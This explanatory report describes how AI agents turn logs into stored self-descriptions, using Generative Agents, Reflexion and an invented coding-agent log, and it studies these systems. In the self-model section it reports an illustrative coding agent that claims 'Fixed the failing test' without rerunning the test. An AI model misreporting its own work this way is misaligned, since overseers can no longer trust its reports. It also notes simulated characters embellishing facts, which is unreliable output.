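# How AI agents turn records of their past actions into beliefs about themselves

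## What a reflection loop is and what counts as a self-model

An AI agent is a program that calls a large language model repeatedly to carry out a task. The program passes the model's output to tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and returns the results to the model as new input. Many agents also keep a log of what they have done. Some periodically have the model read part of that log and write general conclusions, which they store and supply to the model on later tasks. This cycle is a reflection loop, and each stored conclusion is a reflection.

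A reflection can be about the outside world, for example that a customer prefers short emails, or about the agent itself, for example that it rushes or often gets time zones wrong. Two designs from 2023 became models for many later ones. In *Generative Agents*, simulated characters drew general conclusions from their daily observations. *Reflexion* had a language model criticize its own failed attempts before it tried again.

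### Why agents keep their memory outside the model

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, describes deployed models as "largely static" and proposes a sleep phase, still at the research stage, in which a model would integrate new facts.

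The input has a maximum length, the context window, and text outside the window has no effect on the next output. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), usually called CoALA, describes language models as "stateless" because nothing carries over from one call to the next. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, the AI company Anthropic said the main difficulty with long-running agents is that every session starts with no memory of the earlier ones. An agent has continuity only because the surrounding program saves text in files or databases and copies some of it back into the context window.

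An agent can learn a good deal this way. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave a model with frozen weights an external memory of verdicts and corrections. Running on Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a baseline with a fixed retrieval store, and the memory helped it solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The stores also remained useful when the researchers moved them between models. However, a stored statement about the agent itself may not be true of the new model. For example, "I mishandle dates", written while one model ran the agent, can end up in the context window of another model that handles dates well.

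### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which concerns particular events, from semantic memory, which concerns general knowledge. Builders of cognitive architectures, computer programs that imitate the overall organization of human thought, added procedural memory for knowing how to do things. CoALA carried all three over to language agents. In a coding agent they might look like this:

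- Episodic memory: "On Tuesday at 14:10 the date test failed." An entry of this sort, kept roughly as the event happened, is an episodic record.
- Semantic memory: "This project writes dates as day/month/year."
- Procedural memory: a script that runs all the tests before each release.

CoALA defines semantic memory as knowledge about the world and about the agent itself, and it places reflections there, so it had room for a self-model from the start. Rewriting many records into fewer, more general ones is called consolidation. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives a simple example in which a user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent ends up with the single statement that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY.

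The two kinds of entry need different upkeep, and *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes CoALA for naming the distinction without giving any rule for it. The paper argues that a general claim should stand until newer evidence replaces it, whereas a passing experience should fade unless it becomes part of a lasting pattern. The difference matters particularly for self-knowledge, because "I mishandle dates" can later become false even though "I failed a date test on Tuesday" remains true.

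The boundary with procedural memory is also blurry. CoALA counts both the model's weights and the agent's code as procedural memory, and warns that an agent that rewrites its own procedures can introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions. A stored sentence like "always skip the slow tests" doesn't change any code, but it works much like a rule once it is in the context window.

### A log with known causes

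To judge a reflection, you have to know what happened, which is often hard to establish with real agents. The following coding agent's log is invented, so the causes of the events in it are certain. The middle column shows what the agent can read, and the right-hand column shows facts that are not in the log.

| Entry | What the log contains | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date-conversion test failed: wrong date | A broken library shifted the date by one day |
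| 2 | Date-conversion test failed: wrong date | The same library fault |
| 3 | Date-conversion test failed: wrong date | The agent swapped day and month |
| 4 | Refactoring finished, all tests passed | The agent reorganized the code correctly without changing its function |
| 5 | User's remark: "Great, that was fast" | The user liked the speed of the refactoring |
| 6 | Session ended, task incomplete | A one-hour time limit cut the session off |

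### The loop in six steps

The agent first has to *record* events, and the designer must decide how much detail to keep. Entries 1 to 3 look identical because the log holds only the result. A fuller feedback signal (what the environment reports about success or failure) might have identified the function that returned the wrong date. But keeping everything has a drawback, because raw traces mix reusable decisions with temporary file paths and long tool outputs (*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, 2026).

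A *trigger* determines when the agent reflects, such as after a failure, at a fixed hour, or once enough important events have accumulated. If it fires after every failure, the model considers entry 1 alone, then entry 2, then entry 3, and may never consider the successful refactoring. A nightly review would cover all six entries. The designer has to weigh learning from each failure sooner against reviewing more entries together.

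Next the program must *select* the records that the model will read. It might pick the most recent ones, the most similar ones, or only the failures. Selection can distort a conclusion even when every record is accurate. Suppose the agent had also converted forty dates correctly in code without tests. The log would not include them, so three failures out of forty-three would look like three out of three.

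The model then *distills* the selected records into a general statement by answering a question the designer chose. "What did you do wrong?" presupposes that the agent was at fault, whereas "What caused each failure, and what is the evidence?" allows for other causes, such as a broken library. The agent caused only one of the three failures in entries 1 to 3, so "The date library may return the wrong day, so check it first. I once swapped day and month" would be a better reflection than "I mishandle dates". The model could write this only if the records, or some further test, showed which cause was behind each failure.

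At the *store* step the program can add the new reflection to the old ones, merge them, or replace them. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), which concerns agents that control robots, puts distilling and storing into one formula:

Mₖ = F(Mₖ₋₁, ξₖ, rₖ), with |Mₖ| ≤ B

Here Mₖ is the memory after episode k, F is the language model, ξₖ is the sequence of actions the robot carried out, and rₖ is the outcome, recorded as success and a score. The limit B is 32 kilobytes. The model may rewrite the whole memory each time, which lets it discard outdated lessons, but it may also discard a detail that matters later. A store can guard against this by keeping the original records and linking each reflection to the records behind it with an evidence pointer. *Generative Agents* already stored such pointers. With pointers to entries 1, 2 and 3, someone who doubted the reflection "I mishandle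 dates" could at least check those entries.

Du distinguishes three ways of making these choices. Some designs follow fixed rules, such as summarizing after a set number of turns. In others, the model itself calls memory tools. In the third kind, reinforcement learning trains the model to manage its memory.

Finally, the program *reloads* stored text. Some agents load a self-description, such as an identity file, into every session. Others retrieve individual reflections when they seem relevant. According to *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, systems that store lessons from experience usually deliver them at the start of the next task. The designer has to decide whether to load "I mishandle dates" for all work, only for work on dates, or only after another date test fails.

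Reloading closes the loop, because the agent's next actions produce the next records. Du stresses this mutual dependence and warns that one bad write can pollute a store for many steps. This could happen to the invented agent without anyone intending it. After reading that it mishandles dates, the agent could hand every date task back to the user and so never produce the successful conversions that would count against that sentence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more mechanical danger, which is that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher.

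None of the six steps described here checks a reflection against its true cause. Ding and colleagues include validation and rollback in their longer account of how stored information moves through an agent, but the 435 works they coded focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from errors.

### What counts as a self-model

This report uses "self-model" in a functional sense, without implying an inner life. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, count a record as part of an agent's world model when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. They treat the self-model as the part of the world model that covers the agent's capabilities, the boundaries of its knowledge and its uncertainty, and they make no claim about consciousness.

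The same test applies to a somewhat wider class of statements. In this wider sense, an agent's self-model is the set of stored statements about its own character, abilities, commitments and circumstances that influence its later behavior. A diary that no later session loads doesn't count. A passing remark to a user, such as "I'm always careful", counts only if the program stores it and it affects what the agent does afterwards.

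The four kinds of statement differ in what would show them to be wrong:

- Circumstances: "My sessions end after an hour." Entry 6 suggests some limit, and the program's settings can confirm its length. The statement goes stale if the operator changes the setting.
- Ability: "I mishandle dates." Fifty conversions with a working library would test it fairly well.
- Character: "I am thorough." This needs a standard of comparison and conduct across many tasks. The praise in entry 5 concerns one job, and even "I am fast" would be a generous reading of it.
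- Commitments: "I will not guess." No past record makes this true or false. Later conduct keeps the commitment or breaks it.

Upreti and colleagues describe an illustrative case in which a coding agent corrects a comparison in a program, accidentally restores the error in a second edit, and then reports "Fixed the failing test" without rerunning the test. If the agent had stored the commitment "I will rerun tests before reporting success", it would have broken that commitment by making the report, whatever it had written about its own thoroughness.

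Sorting statements this way also shows the mistake in the invented log. The broken library is a fact about the agent's circumstances, but "I mishandle dates" treats it mostly as a fact about the agent's ability. As a result, the agent tries to be more careful when it needs a different library.

### Stored text, behavior and weights

A claim about what an agent is like may refer to its stored text, its behavior, or the dispositions its weights give it, and these can conflict.

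Stored text has no influence until it reaches the model. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) separates statements that are only stored from active ones, which are present where they can affect the next output. It proposes two scores for an identity made up of several statements. Weak persistence is the share of time windows in which every statement is active at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all of them are active at the same step, so it can never exceed the weak score. For example, in a window of three steps, the agent's name might be active at the first, its role at the second and "I will not guess" at the third. This window counts towards weak persistence but not strong persistence. If the agent chooses how to parse a date at the second step, its commitment not to guess cannot affect that choice.

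Putting an instruction in a model's context window does not guarantee that the model will act on it either. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models persona instructions, then measured their questionnaire answers and their behavior. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-rated agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95). It barely changed the model's tendency to give way to a user's conflicting opinion (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero), although the researchers had expected that to rise too.

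Later work by much the same group is more encouraging about specific statements. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, conformity and implicit bias. When a questionnaire about the particular behavior stayed visible in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behavior at about 0.40 on average, excluding implicit bias. That is within the range psychologists report for people's intentions and their behavior. Answers to questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. There were exceptions even with the specific questions, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose overall correlation was negative. When the questionnaire and the behavioral test were in separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for conformity but persisted for implicit bias, which training fixes more firmly.

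A reflection loop resembles the shared conversation because it puts the statement back in the model's context. "Check the order of day and month" would therefore probably guide behavior better than "I am careful", although these experiments used questionnaires, not memories distilled from an agent's own log. Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish a stable tendency that shapes both words and conduct from priming, where the model acts in line with text it has just read. Priming works equally well with false text, so if the coding agent becomes hesitant about dates after reading "I mishandle dates", its hesitation is no evidence that the sentence was true when it was written.

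A model's weights can produce a regular pattern of behavior that no memory file mentions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window. The developers compensated with context resets in the surrounding program, and they caution that such assumptions about a model's limits can become outdated as models improve. A stored statement about the agent's abilities can become outdated in the same way.

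Asking the model directly is a poor way to discover these dispositions. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding needless disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but across five traits their answers correlated with human ratings of their behavior at only 0.09 on average. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. The gap may arise because self-reports and behavior come from different parts of the model's processing. In tests of risk-taking, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the internal directions that shift self-reports are nearly orthogonal to those that shift behavior, so changing one need not change the other.

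Contreras suggests that training teaches models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave that way. If so, the habit probably affects reflections too, because the same sort of model writes them. If a summary of the six-entry log includes "I am thorough", the claim more likely comes from training than from the log, where only one passed refactoring could support it.

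## How Generative Agents infer character from observations

*Generative Agents* put 25 simulated characters into a small computer-game town called Smallville and ran it for two game days. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University and Google wrote a one-paragraph description of each character. John Lin's description presents him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, and includes his opinions of his family and neighbors. The program split each description at the semicolons and stored the phrases as the character's first memories. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then generated the characters' actions, plans and conversations, which the program added to their memories.

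Generative Agents aims to create characters that an onlooker would find believable. These characters don't need to know their own faults, and almost nothing they do in Smallville is a task they can get right or wrong. Even so, the design has all the steps of a reflection loop, and many later agents borrowed individual steps from it.

### The memory stream

Each character has a memory stream, which is a list of short English sentences. Each entry records when it was created and when the program last retrieved it. Most entries are observations of what the character is doing, what others nearby are doing, and the state of objects. The stream for Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe, might include "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". The sentences about Isabella are in the third person, just like the one about the refrigerator. When the model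 later draws conclusions about her, it can use only these sentences and whatever it learned in training about people who work in cafes.

The whole stream was too long for the context window, and summarizing it worked badly, so much depended on how the program selected memories for the model. When the model answered from a summary of everything Isabella had experienced, she said she was passionate about collaborations for events and about cleanliness in a cafe. When it answered from a few well-chosen memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

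### Scoring memories

The program scores each memory on importance, recency and relevance.

When a memory enters the stream, the program prompts the language model to score its importance by rating its "likely poignancy" from 1 to 10, where 1 is an event such as brushing teeth and 10 is one such as a break-up or a college acceptance. Cleaning a room received a 2, and asking one's crush out on a date received an 8.

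Recency falls by half a percent for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, so after *h* hours it is 0.995<sup>*h*</sup>. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current query. The program converts both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the texts are about the same thing.

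The program then rescales each measure, so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the three with equal weights:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The prompt includes as many of the highest-scoring memories as fit. Suppose the query is "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" and Klaus, a sociology student, has four memories in his stream. The raw values in this example are invented.

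| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity to query | Rescaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus is dedicated to his research (an earlier reflection) | 3 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.90 + 1.00 + 1.00 | 2.90 |
| Klaus is reading a book on gentrification | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 + 0.33 + 0.80 | 2.13 |
| Klaus is asking Maria about her research | 21 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.00 + 0.67 + 0.50 | 1.17 |
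| Klaus is eating breakfast | 6 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.74 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 0.74 |

The conversation with Maria scores 0 for recency, although its raw value of 0.90 is not far below the reading's 0.995. This happens because rescaling stretches small differences to the full range. Age therefore counts as heavily as importance even over two days, when no raw value can fall below about 0.79.

The earlier reflection ranks first here, which is probably common. A general statement about what Klaus cares about is more similar to a question about his passions than a record of any single hour in the library is. The program also measures a memory's recency from the last time it was retrieved, so a reflection it often uses stays recent while the observations behind it get older.

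### From observations to reflections

Park and colleagues added reflection because observations alone led to shallow answers. When a user asked Klaus to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with, the agent without reflections picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor Klaus met more often than anyone else, but only in passing. With reflections, the agent picked Maria, because the model could connect Klaus's passion for research with the effort she put into her own.

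The program adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the sum exceeds 150. For example, 40 chores rated 2 and 9 notable events rated 8 add up to 152, enough to start a round. Without the notable events, it would take 76 chores. In practice, the characters reflected two or three times a day. The threshold is a setting that later experiments have varied, and its effect depends on how the model rates events. A model that rated every chore 5 would exceed the threshold after 31 chores.

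Each round begins with the program prompting the model with the latest 100 records to generate the three "most salient high-level questions" that can be answered from them. For Klaus, the model generated the question about his passion and another about his relationship with Maria. The program uses each question as a retrieval query, which can return memories older than the latest 100. It then numbers the retrieved memories and prompts the model for five "high-level insights", each with the numbers of the records that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The program stored this statement in the stream with pointers to those four records as evidence.

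Both prompts push the model to find something. The question "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" presupposes that he has a passion, and a model told to give five insights will usually give five, even if the records support only two. The model also produces the pointers to its evidence itself, and no step checks that the four records support the claim, although Du describes requiring citations as one way to make baseless generalizations less likely.

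Reflections go back into the memory stream, so the model can build further reflections on them. This produces a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly general statements above. The top statement in Klaus's tree is that he is highly dedicated to his research. One of the numbered statements in the sample prompt, "Klaus Mueller enjoys reading a book on gentrification", is itself an earlier reflection. The observations mention Klaus reading such a book, but the model seems to have added the enjoyment. In the next round, the reflection is listed as numbered evidence in the same way as the observations. If the model cites both the reflection and the original observation, it counts the same event twice.

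Plans also go into the memory stream, and Park (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Architecting Generative Agents* that the memories retrieved for a reflection can include them. One of Klaus's plans might be to read and take notes at his desk for three hours from nine in the morning. The model writes that plan using a description of Klaus that may already call him dedicated. Little in Smallville can then stop him from carrying it out, since no book is ever too difficult for him, whereas a coding agent's work can fail tests. So the evidence for Klaus's dedication comes largely from earlier text about his dedication.

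### The summary paragraph

An individual reflection reaches the model only when retrieval selects it. A summary paragraph about the character serves as a standing self-model. The program inserts it into the prompts for planning the day, reacting to events, holding conversations and choosing where to go. To write the paragraph, the program queries the memory stream separately for the character's core characteristics, current daily occupation, and feeling about recent progress in life, and has the model summarize the results of each query.

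The resulting summary describes Eddy Lin, 19, as a student of music theory who loves to explore different styles and is excited about the piece he is composing for a class, but wants to spend more hours on it. The program places Eddy's name, age and traits ("friendly, outgoing, hospitable") before this summary, stores the result for reuse, and rebuilds it at regular intervals. When the model planned Eddy's next day, it set aside 1 to 5 p.m. for the composition. Those four hours of composing then enter the memory stream, where the program can retrieve them for the next summary.

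*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes nearly the whole design as summarization. The language model condenses 100 records into the three questions, the retrieved memories into insights, and the results of the three queries into the paragraph. A fact about Eddy may therefore be condensed several times before it influences his plans. The program attaches evidence pointers to reflections, but the paragraph is plain text and has none.

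The choice of queries also limits what the self-model can contain. The queries cover Eddy's occupation, his core characteristics and his feelings about his progress in life, but not what he does badly or what he has promised to do. Observations of someone's movements and conversations rarely settle how he feels about his progress, so the model's answer to that query is usually a guess, which then goes into the next plan.

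Part of the self-model never changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook with a practical exercise based on Smallville, describes the character's personality text as a constant part of every prompt. This keeps the character recognizable, but no experience can correct the text. It is also hard to tell how much the model infers about a character and how much it repeats from the text. If the model concludes that John Lin is helpful, this may be due more to the phrase "loves to help people", which was in his memory before the simulation began, than to anything he did.

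### What the raters compared

To test the design, the researchers interviewed the characters at the end of the two days. They wrote 25 questions in five groups, covering self-knowledge ("Give an introduction of yourself"), memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events, and reflections. They recruited 100 people to judge the answers. Each rater watched a replay of one character's life and had access to everything in that character's memory stream. For one question from each group, the rater ranked five answers from most to least believable.

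The agent gave four of the five answers, three of them with some or all of its memory switched off. A crowdworker who had watched the replay wrote the fifth in the character's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live has used to rank players. Its σ measures the uncertainty in each rating.

| Source of the answer | Rating | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 29.89 | 0.72 |
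| Agent without reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| Agent without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 | 0.70 |

The full agent scored about three points higher than the agent without reflections. Under TrueSkill's default settings, that gap means raters would prefer the full agent's answer in roughly seven out of ten comparisons. For example, Maria didn't know what Wolfgang might like for his birthday when she had no reflections, despite many conversations with him, but with reflections she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

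*Generative Agents* also reports an effect size of 8.16 standard deviations between the full agent and the agent with no memory. This number depends partly on how many people ranked the agents, so it doesn't measure how strongly they agreed. It is calculated using σ, the uncertainty in an agent's rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in. Four times as many raters would have roughly doubled the effect size even if people's preferences had stayed the same. On the default settings, the full agent would still beat the one with no memory in about 93 out of 100 comparisons, which is a big advantage.

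The crowdworkers' low rating doesn't mean much either. It wasn't significantly different from the memoryless agent's, and Generative Agents used the crowdworkers' answers only as a check on basic competence, not as a measure of the best that people could do.

A bigger limitation for the study of self-models is that the researchers withheld reflections or plans only at the interview, after every character had lived through the two days with the full design. They had a good reason, since separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. They also expect the true differences to be larger than the measured ones, and they may be right. But the experiment shows only that access to reflections makes interview answers more believable. It does not show whether reflecting changed what the characters did in Smallville, because no simulation ran without it.

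### Believable answers and accurate ones

An agent's answer can be believable and still misrepresent its past. Rajiv Patel, a painter, told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the local election too closely. This was plausible for a busy painter, but he had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy and the program failed to retrieve the memory. Tom Moreno's answer was hard to believe, although it included a real memory of a plan. He wasn't sure whether there would be a Valentine's Day party, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at it.

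*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents in general, separating the ability to give a plausible account of one's past from the ability to identify accurately how one's decisions changed. Park and colleagues checked 453 answers about whether one character knew of another and found that six (1.3%) had no basis in the memory stream. They report no such check for statements about what a character is like, and it isn't obvious how one would work, because a model generated both the description of Klaus as dedicated and the hours of reading that support it.

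Much of the field has relied on the same standard. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulated societies and found that 15 of them validated their simulations by subjective judgment alone. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) accepts believability as a test for brainstorming and prototyping but rejects it as a reason to trust a simulation of unknown scenarios.

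Comparing agents with real people is a stricter test. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes later work that built agents from interviews with over 1,000 people and reached 85% fidelity in predicting survey responses. Those agents can be checked against the people they were modeled on. Klaus and coding agents aren't modeled on real people, so they can't be checked this way.

### Embellished memories and borrowed interests

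The characters rarely invented whole events, but they did embellish. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which they had never discussed and which has no source in the memory stream. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbor, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that comes from the model's general knowledge of the economist with the same name. Both examples concern other people, but the same model writes the characters' statements about themselves, and nothing stops it from embellishing those too. Conversations enter the memory stream, so an embellishment that a character says aloud can later return as a memory.

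Isabella's interests are the clearest case of a self-model becoming inaccurate. While she was planning her party, other characters suggested a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event. She rarely said no, even though these ideas had little to do with her interests. Over time the suggestions shaped how she described herself, and when an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!"

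Park and colleagues link this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and also tends to make it polite and cooperative. The link is plausible, but they did not test it by running the town on a model without that training. Isabella may not have made a mistake at all, since people do pick up interests from their friends. But the change is suspect because she agreed to almost everything, so her new interest may reflect the model's tendency to be agreeable more than Isabella's character.

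Her answer might even have nothing to do with memory. A model that tends to give polite answers could say yes to any question of the form "Do you like X?" Asking her about a subject nobody in Smallville had mentioned would have helped to rule this out. One of Klaus's sample answers is more informative, because the question named no subject. When asked what inspired him most, Klaus mentioned his research and creative writing, then local politics, medication development, mathematical patterns in nature and Abigail's art project. John Lin runs the pharmacy and likes to discuss local politics, and Wolfgang is interested in mathematical music. Klaus seems to have adopted subjects from his conversations with other people as his own interests, but the paper doesn't trace the answer to particular memories, so this is a guess.

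*Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related confusion in the same town. Klaus liked to talk about his studies and occasionally mistook Isabella, the cafe owner, for a fellow student. Yu and colleagues wanted to reduce the cost of the simulation, which had run to thousands of dollars for two game days. They report that the original design retrieved 30 to 45 events, or about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, for each conversation. They replaced these events with a summary of about 100 tokens and a short label for the relationship, such as "acquaintances", and say that their agents could then tell who they were talking to.

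GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations behind the models of 2026, so a current agent probably has different error rates. But any agent that logs its conversations and later asks a model to describe the agent's character can still mistake what it agreed to for what it prefers.

### What later systems kept

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) counts the design among three foundational systems for agent memory, and some software libraries reuse parts of it. LangChain's *GenerativeAgentMemory* keeps the running total of importance that triggers reflection. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* keeps the 0.995 decay and the rescaling but does not yet compute relevance. It also has the model rate importance from 1 to 5 by how much an entry contributes to the task. This change is sensible for a working agent, because a failed test may matter a great deal without being poignant.

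In their classroom exercise, van Duijn and colleagues add a fourth term to a memory's retrieval score for its emotional tone, and multiply that term by 1.5 when the tone is negative. Students simulate a cafe where two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, have matching personalities and the same moody manager, but only Dolores has the biased memory. If two of Dolores's memories have equally strong but opposite tones and tie on the other terms, the program retrieves the negative one first. A coding agent with such a score would tend to retrieve its failures before its successes whenever it reflected.

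*CityReal* (2026), which simulates the inhabitants of a city, changes more. Its agents reflect once at the end of each simulated day, whatever has happened. The model reads a summary of the day, up to 24 memories from it, and the eight most relevant existing reflections. It may propose up to four new reflections. Each must include a tendency, the context in which it applies, the supporting evidence and what it implies for future behavior. If a proposal agrees with an existing reflection, the program merges the two and adds the new evidence. It doesn't store a proposal with little evidence as a separate reflection, and it adds at most three new reflections a day.

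The requirement to name a context could have helped Isabella, because "goes along with suggestions when planning an event" describes what she did more cautiously than "is interested in literature". Asking for "up to four" also lets the model propose fewer when little happened that day, while demanding five insights does not. Du warns that in an agent that works for weeks, a single wrong reflection could influence thousands of decisions.

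### The six-entry log in this loop

The coding agent's log contains three failed date tests, a successful refactoring, the user's praise for its speed, and a session that ended with the task incomplete. Suppose the program from Smallville processes this log, and the model rates each failure 4, the refactoring 3, the praise 6 and the unfinished session 5. The total is 26, well short of the threshold of 150, so the agent doesn't reflect. It would need six sessions like this one to do so. The threshold suits characters who constantly record minor observations, such as an empty chair, but a coding agent with a sparse log would hardly ever reflect.

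Suppose the designer lowers the threshold to 25. The unfinished session now triggers a round of reflection. The six short entries all fit into the prompt, so retrieval leaves nothing out. The model might generate questions about what the agent struggles with and how it works, and it then has to produce five insights from six entries.

| Possible insight | Cited entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
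| The agent struggles with date conversion | 1, 2, 3 | A broken library caused two of the three failures |
| The agent is skilled at refactoring | 4 | It did one refactoring correctly |
| The agent works fast | 4, 5 | Both entries concern the same refactoring |
| The user values speed | 5 | The user made one friendly remark |
| The agent leaves work unfinished | 6 | A time limit cut the session off |

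All the pointers lead to the right entries. Someone who followed them would still find no mention of the faulty library.

In the next round, the model could combine "works fast", "struggles with date conversion" and "leaves work unfinished" into the conclusion that the agent is hasty. The query for core characteristics would then likely return that conclusion. No entry records a feeling, but the model would probably still answer the query about the agent's feelings with one, such as frustration with dates. The finished paragraph might describe a quick, somewhat careless agent that is good at refactoring and frustrated by date conversion.

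## How Reflexion turns failed attempts into self-criticism

A coding agent that has just failed a test needs to know what to do differently next time, and a description of its character won't help much. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for this situation. When an agent fails at a task, a language model writes a short first-person criticism of the attempt. The program then resets the task, adds the criticism to the prompt and has the agent try again.

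Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion's method verbal reinforcement. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights over many scored attempts, but Reflexion changes only the text the model reads, so a single failure is enough to change the next attempt.

### The algorithm

Reflexion divides the work among three components. The actor, Mₐ, is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator, Mₑ, scores the attempt, and can be another language model, a set of tests or a simple rule. The self-reflection model, Mₛᵣ, explains in words what went wrong. Trial *t* goes as follows:

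1. The actor works on the task with the memory, *mem*, in its prompt. Its actions and the environment's responses form a trajectory, τₜ.
2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ).
3. If the score counts as a success, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a verbal reflection, srₜ.
5. The program appends srₜ to *mem*, resets the environment and starts the next trial. If *mem* now holds more than Ω reflections, the oldest drops out.

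Shinn and colleagues usually set Ω, the maximum number of stored reflections, between one and three because the context windows of 2023 were short. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still keeps three, to save tokens. A Reflexion agent keeps its reflections across repeated attempts at one task but doesn't carry them over to the next task.

*Reflexion* calls its buffer of reflections "episodic", which is confusing because the episodic records are in the trajectory. The paper treats the trajectory as short-term memory.

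Step 4 is the difficult one because a score of "fail" doesn't show which of thirty actions was the mistake. The self-reflection model has to find the action aᵢ that led to the later trouble and name a better one, aᵢ′. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem. Reflexion uses a language model to solve it, and the model will produce a fluent answer whether or not the trajectory contains enough information for a correct one.

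### How the program detects failure

ALFWorld is a text game with household tasks, such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. The game signals only that a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a simple rule for detecting failure. The agent reflects if it repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions.

HotPotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Here the program reports whether the agent's answer exactly matches the correct one, which can reveal the correct answer when there are only two options. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been in more bands. The agent answered Doherty, which the program marked as incorrect, and then answered Craig, although on the second attempt it had counted seven bands for each of them. In the accompanying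 reflection, the agent wrote about researching past and current bands, but it could have arrived at Craig just by eliminating Doherty.

For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests of its own and runs its code against them. This is the most realistic of Reflexion's evaluators because agents in real use seldom have correct answers to check their work against, but it can be wrong.

### Results from 2023

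On ALFWorld, a GPT-3 agent using reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of the same agent retrying without them. The agent without reflections stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. It often believed it was holding an object it had never picked up, and reflections removed almost all of these errors.

The other main results, mostly with GPT-4, were more mixed:

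| Task | Model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, agent searches Wikipedia | GPT-4 | 39% | 51% |
| HotPotQA, relevant passages supplied | GPT-4 | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, short Python functions | GPT-4 | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| HumanEval | StarChat-beta, a weaker model | 26% | 26% |

These models are several generations old, so the scores are outdated, but the reason for the loss on MBPP still matters. Programs that passed all the tests the agent had written were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. In those cases the loop ended at step 3 and the agent submitted faulty code without writing any criticism.

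Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections weren't helpful.

### Does the explanation help?

An agent might succeed on its second attempt simply because it can see its first. To test this, Shinn and colleagues gave an agent its most recent trajectory on HotPotQA, then added the usual verbal reflection for comparison. Adding the reflection raised accuracy 8 percentage points above that with the trajectory alone.

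The Reflexion paper interprets this result as a benefit of first-person explanation. The experiment supports the claim that explanation helps, but it doesn't show whether the first person matters, because no version of the agent received the same advice in impersonal form. "Check both musicians' past bands" might have worked as well as "I should have checked both musicians' past bands".

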